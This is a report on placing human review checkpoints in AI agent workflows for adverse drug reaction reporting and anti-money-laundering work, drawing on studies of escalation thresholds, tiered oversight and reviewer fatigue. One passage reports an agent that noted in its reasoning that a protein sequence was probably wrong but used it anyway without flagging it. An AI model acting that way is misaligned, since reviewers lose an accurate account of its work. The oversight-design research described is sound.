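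An approval before an irreversible action covers that specific action, such as sending a particular version of a report to a particular authority or opening a particular bank account. It guards against mistakes that a review of the text cannot catch, such as when a physician approves a narrative on Monday and the agent submits a revised one on Tuesday. *Guarded Commits* notes that the code-hosting service GitHub ties an approval to the exact change under review, but not to the evidence the approver saw, the policy in force or the path the agent took. A drug company would want an approval to lapse if the report or its source documents change.

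Reviewing the final output is the most familiar arrangement, and it lets someone see whether the parts fit together. But a plausible output can rest on a broken step. Burugupalli and colleagues describe a system that ranks hospitals as trial sites. Its components correctly extract the trial's requirements and retrieve past recruitment figures, but the hand-off loses the data on the hospitals' current capacity. A reviewer can reject an absurd ranking, but this one looks reasonable, and nothing on the screen suggests that capacity mattered. They consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm.

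Sampling afterwards suits steps where mistakes are easy to correct, because it comes too late for the sampled cases if their effects are hard to undo. It is also the only position in the table from which a person can compare many cases, so it can reveal errors that no single case would show. For example, the quality tool at a packaging site rated every incident too low, but none of the ratings looked wrong by itself.

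The company also has to decide whether every case stops for review. Safin and Balta use "checkpoint" only for a fixed pause that happens however good the output seems, and "escalation" for a pause that the agent starts itself. A fixed pause is right if the step needs review whatever the agent produces. Escalation is right if the agent's reliability varies and the system can recognise doubtful cases while it is running. In one of their examples, a public body's agent sorted incoming documents and emailed each one to the responsible department. The designers first considered having an expert approve every email, but as the sorting became more accurate, they decided to send only low-confidence items to an expert. They could do this because the person who received a misdirected document would notice, whereas a regulator would not notice a report that never arrived.

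### Draft-and-queue

In a draft-and-queue design, the agent prepares an action completely but cannot carry it out until a clinician releases it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) reserves the highest of its four levels for medical agents of this kind. The agent might collect earlier test results, draft an order for a scan and place it in a queue for signature. Systems that only give written advice leave the clinician to turn it into an order, which takes time and can introduce copying errors.

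Safin and Balta call the underlying technique write staging. The agent writes to a provisional record, and the official record changes only when someone commits the draft. Until then, a mistake that would have been hard to reverse is easy to reverse. Staging gives the reviewer something definite to look at and also lowers the risk of the agent's own action.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested the arrangement in a randomised study with actors as patients. AMIE, a diagnostic system, interviewed the patient without giving medical advice, then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviewed both on a screen the researchers had designed with physicians. The evaluation focused on the diagnoses and treatment plans after the physician's approval, so it mainly measures how the system and physician perform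 together. A good result could come from careful review or from drafts that didn't need review.

The design has two predictable problems. The first is that reviewers may approve drafts without checking them properly, because releasing a draft takes one click and correcting it takes work. Ye and colleagues point to studies of decision support in which clinicians either accepted suggestions too readily or stopped paying attention to alerts. The second is that a draft stays unreleased until someone clicks. A drug company's reporting deadline keeps running in the meantime, so the company's queue should alert a second physician several days before a report is due.

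### Automated checks before a person

People's attention is limited, so many designs run software checks before asking a person. One n8n workflow in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* reads invoices. Software repairs the format of the model's output, checks for duplicates and matches the invoice against a database. If the match is ambiguous, the workflow messages a person and waits for an answer.

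*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the software checks with more language models. Its system, TAO, imitates a hospital hierarchy. Up to three agents in the first tier, in roles such as nurse or pharmacist, assess a case. Each gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent recommends escalation, the case can go to a second tier of up to two agents, and from there to a single agent in the third. The system can also request a human clinician.

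Kim and colleagues report that TAO beat other single-agent and multi-agent methods on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2 percentage points. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it answered 62.0% of ethical questions about triage as intended, compared with 57.1% for the next best method. The benchmarks consist of separate questions and requests, many of which test whether a model refuses to do something harmful. None of the benchmarks tests an agent on a procedure in which it could skip a step.

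Removing the first tier reduced safety the most, and putting the strongest models there worked nearly as well as using them everywhere. These results fit the case for checking early, but two problems weaken the evidence. Removing the first tier took away three agents, while removing the third took away one. The experiment also used a benchmark that the paper defines as "lower is safer", yet the paper treats higher scores as better.

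In a separate study, six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios. TAO alone got 8 right (40%), and with the doctors' feedback it got 12 right (60%). The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. The feedback corrected four wrong answers and didn't change any right ones to wrong, which is encouraging but is based on only four cases. The doctors agreed moderately on when human oversight was necessary and hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the safety risks.

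TAO tended to request human review when its agents were confident but rated the stakes as high. A design that escalated only on low confidence would have missed those cases. The higher tiers could also refuse escalations, with the second tier sending back 15% of the cases it received from the first and the third sending back about 30% of those from the second. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. If so, several tiers can agree on a wrong answer, and the case may never reach a human. A company that puts automated checks in front of a reviewer therefore needs someone to sample the cases those checks clear without sending them to the reviewer.

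### Placing checkpoints for an adverse reaction report

The table below applies the three stages to the case of the woman with liver failure. VITAL rates a whole system in one use, so scoring each step is an adaptation. The scores are judgements, and another company could reasonably choose different ones. The design assumes that a workflow engine calls the agent at each step and gives it credentials for that step only. Answers that take effect without a person's involvement count as level 7. Patient impact is 1.25 at every step because the report mainly affects what regulators learn about the medicine, rather than this patient's treatment.

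| Step | Risk before any review | Checkpoint | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake: the agent closes contacts that it does not consider adverse reaction reports | High: 7 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 16.4 | A person confirms each closure that mentions both a medicine and a health problem, and samples the rest | No later reviewer sees a closed contact |
| Validity: the agent decides whether the report meets the four criteria | High: 7 × 1.25 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 10.9 | A person looks at reports on hold within two days | If the agent is wrong, the 15 days are already running |
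| Duplicate search: the agent proposes matches | Moderate: 5 × 1.25 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 7.8 | Software confirms from the trace that the search ran, and a person confirms each match | A false match makes a second patient disappear |
| Coding: the agent proposes terms | Moderate: 5 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 6.3 | No separate stop, but sampling afterwards | The reporter's words stay beside the code, so correction is easy |
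| Seriousness and due date: the agent sets the category | High: 7 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 16.4 | Software calculates the date, and a person reviews every "non-serious" decision | A false "non-serious" moves the EU deadline from 15 days to 90 |
| Narrative: the agent summarises the sources | Low: 2 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 3.9 | A reviewer reads the sources against the narrative, despite the score | Without the sources, nobody would miss the paracetamol |
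| Submission: the agent sends the report | High: 7 × 1.25 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 10.9 | A physician releases a staged draft, and the approval lapses if anything changes | An amendment can correct the report but cannot unsend it |

The mother's case would pause for human review twice, first when someone confirms that the daughter's call and the doctor's email concern the same patient, and again when the physician checks the narrative against the sources and releases the report. Most of the other human checks apply only when the agent decides that a case matters less and closes it, holds it or calls it non-serious, because those decisions remove a case from view or slow it down. The number of cases sent to people and the right sample sizes depend on the volume of reports.

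The score misleads for the narrative, where an error can be hard to find even though the level of autonomy is low. Leaving out the paracetamol is a judgement about what matters, yet summarising is at level 2 because it supposedly involves no judgement.

The value chosen for patient impact also strongly affects the ratings. A company could argue that losing a serious report is a safety-critical failure and use 3.0. The four steps at level 7 would then be rated critical and the other three very high. The steps would stay in the same order, because the same factor applies to all of them, and that order determines which steps get scarce reviewers first.

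### A report discarded at intake

Suppose the company has only one checkpoint, a thorough review of each finished report. On 2 March the daughter phones about her mother's yellow skin and says she blames the paracetamol. The agent concludes that she is not reporting a reaction to the company's tablets and closes the call. On 9 March the hospital doctor's email arrives. The agent turns it into a complete report with the right diagnosis, laboratory results and codes. It sets the due date as 24 March.

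The reviewer compares every statement with the email and finds no mistake, because those documents contain none. But the company learned of the case on 2 March, so the report is due on 17 March. If the duplicate search covers only accepted reports, it will not reveal the call either. If the doctor had not written, there would have been no report to review.

Performance figures would not expose the problem. Suppose 1,000 contacts arrive in a month and the agent closes 300 of them, 12 wrongly. If the reviewer finds every error in the other 700, her catch rate is 100%, because it counts only errors that reach her, but 12 patients are still missing from the safety database. A random sample of 60 of the 300 closed contacts would include two or three of the 12 on average. That is enough to reveal a pattern if the person reading the sample recognises them, and the company could then search the remaining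 closures for similar cases.

Reports can disappear in this way without any AI. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2026) to the American arm of Novo Nordisk describes serious violations of adverse event reporting rules, found during an inspection in early 2025. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), the company's procedures allowed staff to reject or cancel a report if the person reporting the event believed the drug had not caused it. Kartal Allen (2026) writes that two of the violations concerned deaths associated with semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy. The company had invalidated the report of one of those deaths.

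An agent that followed such a procedure perfectly would discard the same reports faster, and its trace would show every prescribed step. Reviewers therefore have to judge closed contacts against the regulation as well as the company's SOP.

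## Checkpoint designs in drug safety and financial compliance

Researchers and companies have described several systems in which agents prepare drug safety or financial crime work for a person to finish. These systems involve the person at different points. In one, an assessor scores evidence that agents have collected. In another, an expert sends individual sections of a report back for revision. None of the published accounts gives both the number of errors that reached the reviewer and the number the reviewer missed.

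### Causality assessment with MARCA

A drug safety physician reviewing the case of the woman with liver failure has to judge how likely it is that the blood pressure tablets caused it. A common aid is the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions on matters such as timing, other possible causes and test results. Each answer adds or subtracts points. A total of 0 or less means the causal link is doubtful, 1 to 4 possible, 5 to 8 probable, and 9 or more definite.

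*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) divides this work among four agents. One searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, and summarises up to three articles about the drug and the reaction. Another checks whether the product label lists the reaction. A third decides whether the reaction is a sign that others can observe or a symptom that only the patient can feel. This only approximates the scale's criterion, which is whether objective evidence confirmed the reaction. Yellow skin, for example, would count as a sign even if no doctor had seen it. The last agent reads the case data and the literature summary, then writes an assessment of factors such as timing and other causes.

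A junior assessor then reads what the agents wrote and awards the points for each question. MARCA's results therefore come from a person working from the agents' reasoning.

Lopez and colleagues tested this on 215 reports from FDA's adverse event database. A report can name several drugs and several reactions, so they assessed each drug-reaction pair separately, for a total of 1,562 pairs. A junior assessor scored every pair for the reference, and a senior expert reviewed and reconciled the scores. The final category matched the reference in 79.4% of pairs.

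| Category in the reference | Pairs | Same category with MARCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful | 867 | 765 (88%) |
| Possible | 685 | 470 (69%) |
| Probable | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Definite | 0 | – |

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, since an assessor who called every pair doubtful would have matched 55.5% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement by chance. Given how often each side used each category, about 50% of pairs would match by chance, and MARCA achieved 59% of the possible improvement over that level (κ = 0.587). Agreement was perfect on five of the ten questions only because both sides scored every pair 0. Reports to the database rarely include the information needed to answer such questions, such as the drug's concentration in the blood.

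Agreement was lowest on the question about other causes (κ = 0.27). MARCA's score was lower in 205 pairs and higher in 23. The answer to this question can change how a case is classified. Suppose the timing of the mother's illness earns 2 points, her laboratory results earn 1, and the remaining questions score 0. If the assessor accepts paracetamol as an alternative cause, the scale subtracts 1 point, and the total of 2 makes the link "possible". If the assessor rules paracetamol out, the scale adds 2 points, and the total of 5 makes it "probable".

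Several features of the study weaken the 79.4% result. One report supplied 371 of the pairs, almost a quarter. The paper refers to "the junior assessor" when describing both the reference and the MARCA scores, and if that was one person, the agreement partly measures that person's consistency. The human scoring also makes the result harder to compare with earlier work. The best set-up in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* reached 63.3%, but it used single models and different reports.

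Lopez and colleagues also gave the agents similar cases that experts had already scored. In a subset of 60 pairs, agreement on other causes rose from 65% to 83%, but some improvement was likely on any second attempt because the researchers had chosen pairs whose first scores disagreed with the reference on at least one question. The example cases came from the same test set, and the researchers could not verify where the saved scores came from.

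The MARCA study did not measure how often the agents' reasoning was wrong, how often the junior assessor noticed, or whether the arrangement saved time. It presents MARCA as support for expert judgement and gives no grounds for using it as more than that.

### Why agreement with one expert is a weak measure

Anyone can check the age an agent enters for a patient against the source document, but there is often no such document for causality. It may never be clear whether the tablets or the paracetamol damaged the mother's liver, so the agent's assessment has to be compared with another person's judgement, and competent physicians can disagree.

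Suppose three physicians independently assess 100 cases. They all agree on 70 and split two to one on the other 30. Two agents each match the first physician in 80 cases. One agent disagrees with her only in split cases, where at least one of her colleagues also disagreed with her. The other disagrees with her only in unanimous cases, so it contradicts all three physicians 20 times. Both agents score 80%, but the first is about as good as a colleague, and the second is unfit for use.

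The measure also records an error when the agent is right and the expert is wrong. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a short review of generative AI in hospital administration, describes a test in which a model extracted data for quality reports and agreed with manual review 90% of the time. In 4 of the 10 disagreements, the mistake was in the manual review. Errors that the expert and the agent share are harder to find, because if both overlook the paracetamol, their agreement counts as a success.

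Lopez and colleagues recommend a larger panel of independent assessors, with the majority view as the reference. Their own reference was not based on independent assessments, because the senior expert started from the junior assessor's scores. A majority vote alone would still not distinguish a two-to-one split from a unanimous decision. A company that sets up such a panel should therefore also record how often its members agree, and look first at the cases where the agent contradicts all of them.

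### Target safety reports, revised section by section

Target safety assessment takes place years before anyone can report an adverse reaction. When a company is considering a drug that would act on a certain protein, the target, scientists collect evidence from human genetics, animal studies and existing drugs. They then write a report on whether blocking or activating that protein could harm people.

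*TSASSISTANT* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts these reports at the drug company Roche. Research agents each write a section on one kind of evidence, and other agents combine the findings into an overall risk assessment. Software compares the citations in each section with the evidence the agent retrieved. An expert then reviews the draft section by section, and can edit the text, add sources or tell the responsible agent to revise it.

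Zheng and colleagues have experts review sections so that a mistake, such as a wrong finding about mice lacking the protein, does not spread into later conclusions. But the review begins after the system has drafted the whole report. By then, the risk assessment may already rest on the wrong finding and need correcting too.

To test whether revisions harm a report, the researchers prepared 12 requests, applied each to a separate copy, and compared the text before and after. A domain expert labelled every changed sentence as beneficial, neutral or harmful. A change was harmful if it introduced a factual error or lost correct information.

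| What the request was about | Changed sentences | Beneficial | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 20 | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Completeness | 274 | 79.9% | 2.6% |
| Order of importance | 113 | 66.4% | 8.0% |
| Consistency between sections | 63 | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| All | 470 | 72.6% | 5.3% |

Revision helped far more often than it hurt, but it made 25 sentences worse. Requests to make sections consistent were the riskiest, and one in seven of the resulting changes was harmful. After such a request, the reviewer needs to see every changed sentence, including those the request did not mention. Otherwise, an expert who asks for one correction may unknowingly approve a new error.

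A single expert did the labelling. Zheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that the expert could check the labels against public databases. That argument is stronger here than it would be for causality. It is weaker for order of importance, where they attribute some of the harm to moving down material that the expert considered equally important.

In another test, the agent had to find the animal version of a human target protein, which helps scientists choose a species for animal studies. Of 124 sequences that could be compared with an expert's choice, 86 were identical, 21 were nearly identical, and 17 (13.7%) were substantially different. In several of those 17 cases, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the sequence was probably the wrong variant but used it anyway. A reviewer would probably need to read the trace to notice this.

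Zheng and colleagues wrote the 12 requests themselves, so the experiment tests how the agent responds to requested changes, but not whether an expert reading the draft would notice what needs changing. They did not measure the time saved or the errors left in finished reports.

### Knowledge-graph agents for safety monitoring

Pfeiffer, Majlatow and two colleagues describe an early-stage project with a broader task. Experts who monitor medicines have to search scientific papers, case reports and social media, then decide whether a reported problem is new. The project stores what it extracts from these sources in a knowledge graph, a database that records facts as links between things, such as one drug interacting with another. When an expert asks a question, an agent turns it into a database query and bases its answer on the result.

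For longer tasks, the researchers plan to train agents on recordings of experts doing the same work on a computer. Agents could learn the experts' shortcuts along with their skills, so a company would want to check the recordings against its SOP before training.

The expert starts the work, interprets the answers, and can query the database directly. In the design, each stored fact links to its source document, which would let a reviewer check the fact quickly. The links would not reveal papers that the extraction software wrongly left out.

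In 2025 the team had preliminary evidence that language models could extract the information and write the queries, and that small models were sufficient for most of the work. It had not yet validated the answers or the agents' multi-step work, or developed a way to evaluate compliance. The project therefore offers a design but no evidence about how well the expert's checkpoint works.

### Case intake, coding, literature screening and narratives

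No published study of adverse reaction processing appears to count errors both before and after human review. The available figures cover speed, one part of the job, or similar work in hospitals.

European Drug Safety & AI's *Human in the Loop AI for Pharmacovigilance Case Intake* (2026) announced a talk at a Barcelona conference by the head of global pharmacovigilance at Wörwag Pharma. The talk was about a system that turns emails into E2B(R3) reports, with two levels of quality control. An early time study suggested that processing time fell from about 90 minutes per case to about 15, "pending formal validation". The announcement includes no error figures, so the 75 minutes saved could have come from eliminating unnecessary typing or from skipping checks.

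Drug companies also have to screen medical journals for adverse reactions. Venugopal cites a study in which language models found 97% of the relevant publications and rejected 67% of the irrelevant ones. If 50 of 1,000 articles are relevant, a model with these rates would pass about 362 articles to the reviewer and wrongly reject one or two of the relevant ones.

The closest evidence on coding comes from *Who Fails Where?* (2026), which tested a language model on extracting data from ultrasound reports about endometriosis. The model was 97.3% accurate for dates and 92.7% for numbers, but only 77.3% for categories and 80.0% for free text, where it had to interpret negation or match different expressions to a fixed vocabulary. MedDRA coding involves the same kind of matching, and a format check would not catch matching errors. The human staff in the study tended to fail on different types of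 field from the model, which is a good reason to combine the two.

For narratives, the hospital studies in *Beyond accuracy and time saved* are the nearest substitute for direct evidence. In one, researchers examined 356 clinical notes that AI had drafted from conversations with patients. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and errors that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. The median edit changed 9% of a note's text, but the amount of editing doesn't show whether clinicians fixed the errors. In another study, the median time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10. Of the 11 summaries that researchers sampled for safety, 9 contained at least one error that a therapist needed to verify.

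### Money mule alerts at a Singapore bank

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore bank OCBC looks for the accounts of money mules, people who receive stolen money in their bank accounts and pass it on. The system is not an agent, because its language model follows a fixed sequence and does not choose the steps. It is still a useful case because the bank has figures from live use.

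A conventional machine learning model scores each customer on 280 features, such as how quickly money leaves the account after it arrives. A statistical method calculates how much each feature contributed to the score, and a language model turns the ten largest contributions into a short explanation. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 customers a week, and three full-time analysts can investigate about 100 of them. The analysts read the explanations and make the decisions.

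Analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so at those rates analysts would confirm about 269 money mules a month instead of 129. But the volume is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues also report 100 reviewed cases a week for four weeks, or 400 in all.

The confirmation rate shows that analysts spend little time on false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many mules the bank misses. In a test on past cases, about one mule in five scored below the alert threshold, and that test covered only customers somebody had already reviewed. Nobody knows how many mules there are among the thousands of customers no analyst looks at.

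The explanations may also have raised the confirmation rate. Analysts read the case for suspicion before they confirm an alert, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may influence the decision. They had evaluators rate explanations of 20 alerts. The model they chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness, and the models they tested sometimes overstated a feature's contribution tenfold. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the evaluation left out the more worrying case of an innocent customer with a high score, for whom the same model would write an equally fluent list of red flags.

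Analysts said the explanations reduced their effort. To test whether the explanations also improved their decisions, the bank could show the same alerts to some analysts with explanations and to others without.

### Drafting reports of suspicious activity

When a US bank detects suspicious activity, it generally has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The hardest part of the report is the narrative of who did what, when, where and how. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) present a system of agents that drafts this narrative. One agent identifies the likely type of crime, and a planning agent then starts specialised agents that examine, for example, payment volumes or locations. Another agent writes the draft, and a further one compares it with the case data and flags discrepancies. An investigator then edits the result. Naik and colleagues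 deliberately avoided an "approve-and-go" design in which the investigator only has to click.

The reported time savings of 61% are based on ratings, not measured times. Six experienced investigators rated the efficiency gain at an average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided this by 5 to get a percentage. By that method, the lowest possible rating would count as a saving of 20%. The 70% figure for the completeness of the drafts comes from a rating of 3.52, converted in the same way.

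An earlier trial in the same paper is more informative about checkpoints. When the researchers simply gave case data to general language models, the models invented transactions and interactions in complex cases. Checking and correcting the drafts took up all the time saved by drafting them quickly. Naik and colleagues do not count the errors in the new system's drafts or the errors investigators corrected, so a reader cannot tell how much of this problem remains.

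### Alert investigations, benchmarks and vendors' claims

More recently, *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reported on a December benchmark of how well 14 models investigated alerts by themselves in 79 anti-money-laundering cases. To pass, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate an alert and write an accurate record that the bank could defend. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37%.

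Across all models, 65% of attempts matched the human analysts' decision, but only 28% also met the standard for the record. The ungrounded answers in the know-your-business experiment followed a similar pattern. The average pass rate fell to 13% in cases with ten or more counterparties, and in 24 of the 79 cases, no model passed.

For a checkpoint, the type of error the models make matters more than how they rank. In 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than wrong data. In those cases, an analyst who only verifies the facts in the agent's summary would find them correct and approve the wrong conclusion. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they raised needless ones, so an analyst who sees only the escalated alerts would miss those models' more common mistake.

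Bretton AI, which ran the benchmark, sells AI services to banks, and its standard for a correct decision was again human judgement. The other available result, reported by O'Donoghue (2026) in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*, supports the same conclusion. The evaluation company Cove Labs tested models from four leading developers on 110 scenarios written by experts, and the headline reports that the best got one in three risk ratings wrong.

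Vendors and their customers are more optimistic. The Omaha bank FNBO says that agents halve the time it takes to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*), and Verafin makes the same claim in its case study of the bank. The time saving, even if real, does not show whether investigators still find what the agents miss.

Accuracy claims also need scrutiny. RegTech Analyst's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%* reports a trial in which agents and investigators agreed on more than 98% of decisions. But nearly all sanctions alerts are false, usually because a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. causaLens' *98% to 1%* describes a financial firm with about 105,000 screening alerts a month, of which 95% to 98% were false. If 98% are false, software that dismissed every alert would agree with a perfect investigator 98% of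 the time but miss all of the about 2,100 real matches each month.

causaLens claims that its own agents missed none in an early phase. The strength of that claim depends on how many real matches the test contained. If there were 100, for instance, a true miss rate of up to about 3% would still be consistent with finding them all. At this firm, 3% would be some 60 missed matches a month.

### How the two fields differ

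| | Drug safety | Financial compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the truth becomes known | At once for facts in a source document, often never for causality | Often quickly for a sanctions match, months later or never for laundering |
| Cost of a missed case | A later warning about a risk, and a breach of the reporting rules | Stolen money moves on, and the bank may face a penalty |
| Cost of a false alarm | Wasted work and noise in the database | Wasted work, and trouble for an innocent customer |
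| Volume | More than two million reports to FDA in 2025, from all sources | About 105,000 screening alerts a month at one firm, according to its vendor |
| Control over volume | Very little, since every valid report needs processing | Some, since the bank can set the threshold for certain alerts |

The last row explains much of the difference in design. OCBC set its threshold partly to give three analysts a queue they could manage. A drug company cannot process only the hundred most worrying reports each week, so when volume grows, it has to hire more people or review each report less thoroughly. The bank would have to sample customers below the threshold to learn what it misses, as with contacts closed at intake.

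A bank does at least find out later whether some of its decisions were right. OCBC used police seizure orders as one source for labeling known mules, and a bank can trace such an order back to an alert that an agent or analyst closed months earlier. The police find only some mules and may take a long time to act. But because the orders come from outside the bank's review process, they can reveal errors that the agent and the analyst share.

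In drug safety, a second reporter sometimes exposes an agent's mistake, as when the hospital doctor's email shows that an agent wrongly closed the daughter's call. Later evidence seldom settles whether a drug caused the event. The company can now use the source documents to test whether its reviewers notice a wrong age or a missing drug, but it can test their causality judgements only against those of other experts.

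## Deciding which cases a person checks, and how thoroughly

Setting a threshold to suit the number of analysts, as OCBC does, keeps the workload realistic, but a bank would also want to know whether the threshold escalates the right alerts and whether an analyst should spend five minutes or an hour on each. Any company with a checkpoint has to decide which cases to escalate and how long a reviewer should spend on each one. Both decisions depend on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm an undetected error does, and how reliably the reviewer finds errors.

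### Risk scores and thresholds

A risk score is a number, often from 0 to 100, that estimates how dangerous it would be to let the agent proceed alone. Cases that score at or above a threshold go to a person, and the rest go ahead without review. The missed-danger rate is the share of dangerous cases that go ahead without review. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that go to a person. Lowering the threshold reduces missed dangers but adds false alarms.

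The drug company's agent in the earlier example closes 300 contacts a month as "not an adverse reaction", 12 of them wrongly. In this version of the example, software scores each closure and a person reviews those at or above the threshold. The figures below are invented, and are based on a penalty of 1 for each needless review and the assumption that the reviewer recognises every wrong closure she sees.

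| Threshold | Wrong closures missed (of 12) | Right closures escalated (of 288) | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 5 (42%) | 3 (1%) | 28 | 253 | 2,503 |
| 50 | 2 (17%) | 29 (10%) | 39 | 129 | 1,029 |
| 20 | 1 (8%) | 115 (40%) | 120 | 165 | 615 |
| 0 | 0 (0%) | 288 (100%) | 288 | 288 | 288 |

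If a missed report costs five times as much as a needless review, a threshold of 80 is cheapest. At 50 times as much, the best threshold is 50, and at 500 times, the company should review every closure. The scoring software is equally accurate in all three cases, so its accuracy alone can't determine the threshold.

When the system has a reliable estimate of the probability that the agent is right, p, the company can calculate the threshold directly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare the cost of a review with the average cost of acting, which is the probability of an error times its cost. Escalation is cheaper when

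p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If a review takes 10 minutes and an error takes 600 minutes to fix, the threshold rises to 98.3%.

An agent's own judgement is a poor source for this probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks with recorded human decisions, such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. They gave each model a hint whose accuracy was known and estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. That threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, both from the same developer. Without the hint, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and situation.

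Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87% when it was told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating and was allowed to reason for longer. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the same instruction without extra reasoning made almost no difference. Further training made Qwen's decisions nearly perfect when the prompt stated how accurate the hint was, but only about 84% correct when it didn't.

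Newer models may judge themselves better, but a company can avoid relying on their self-assessment by keeping the threshold for human review in software outside the agent. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes such a design for content moderation. A separate model estimates whether the language model's decision is right, and the system compares that estimate with a threshold based on costs. The company still needs to check the estimates against a measured error rate.

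### Comparing the agent with the reviewer

The formula above assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns agents that refer work to more capable agents, replaces the 1 with the reviewer's reliability. If a reviewer decides 90% of cases correctly, and the figures are again 10 and 600 minutes, the agent should escalate only when it is less than 88.3% likely to be right. An agent that is 95% likely to be right should go ahead, since the reviewer is less likely to be right.

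That calculation suits a reviewer who decides the case afresh. A reviewer who checks the agent's answer can help even if she would do worse than the agent on her own. Suppose she catches half the errors and never spoils a correct answer. A review then saves 300 minutes on average when there is an error, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 3.3% (10 ÷ 300). The two arrangements can look identical on an organisation chart. But if the agent is 95% likely to be right, a review is worthwhile only when the reviewer checks its answer instead of deciding the case afresh.

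Researchers have studied this choice for decades. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the simplest method, in which a classifier declines to answer when it is unsure, to the work of C. K. Chow. In 2018 Madras and colleagues objected that this method ignores how well the person would do. They proposed learning to defer, in which a system learns from past cases when a person is likely to do better. For example, if a reviewer is better than the agent at judging seriousness but worse at coding a letter in a language she barely reads, the system would send her the first task and keep the second.

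If one reviewer outperformed everyone else, that rule, taken literally, would send her every case, however many there were. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud detection company Feedzai, therefore add limits on each person's workload and different costs for different errors. Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each alert, then looks for the split of each batch between the software and the team that minimizes the cost of errors. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

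### A reviewer who tires

A workload limit still treats a reviewer as equally accurate on her first and fiftieth cases of the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models how accuracy changes with workload. Its simulated experts improve during a warm-up and then decline. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then falls towards 50%. Only cases sent to the expert add to her fatigue, so the system has to account for how each escalation will affect her accuracy on later ones.

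*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents that ask a person to approve actions such as deleting files. Turan collected 125 possible actions, deliberately including many hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Turan used fixed rules to score the clear cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku to score the others from 0 to 100. The penalty was 1 for a false alarm, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that needed blocking.

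With those costs, and assuming every action is either safe or should be blocked, a person should review an action when the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2% (1 ÷ 50). Haiku's scores could not separate the actions that finely. The lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything, and catching every dangerous action meant a false-alarm rate of about 100%. Turan acknowledges that this result depends on the 50-to-1 cost ratio.

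The simulation then adds a reviewer whose reliability falls with the number of reviews:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Her reliability falls to 80% at the 35th review and 50% at the 50th, and it stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

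| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through with full escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the safest policy sends the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions, far more than she can review reliably. Asking her when she is tired still helps, because she stops one dangerous action in five and an unreviewed action always gets through. Escalating the other 45 does harm because each harmless action she reviews makes her less reliable on any dangerous ones that come later.

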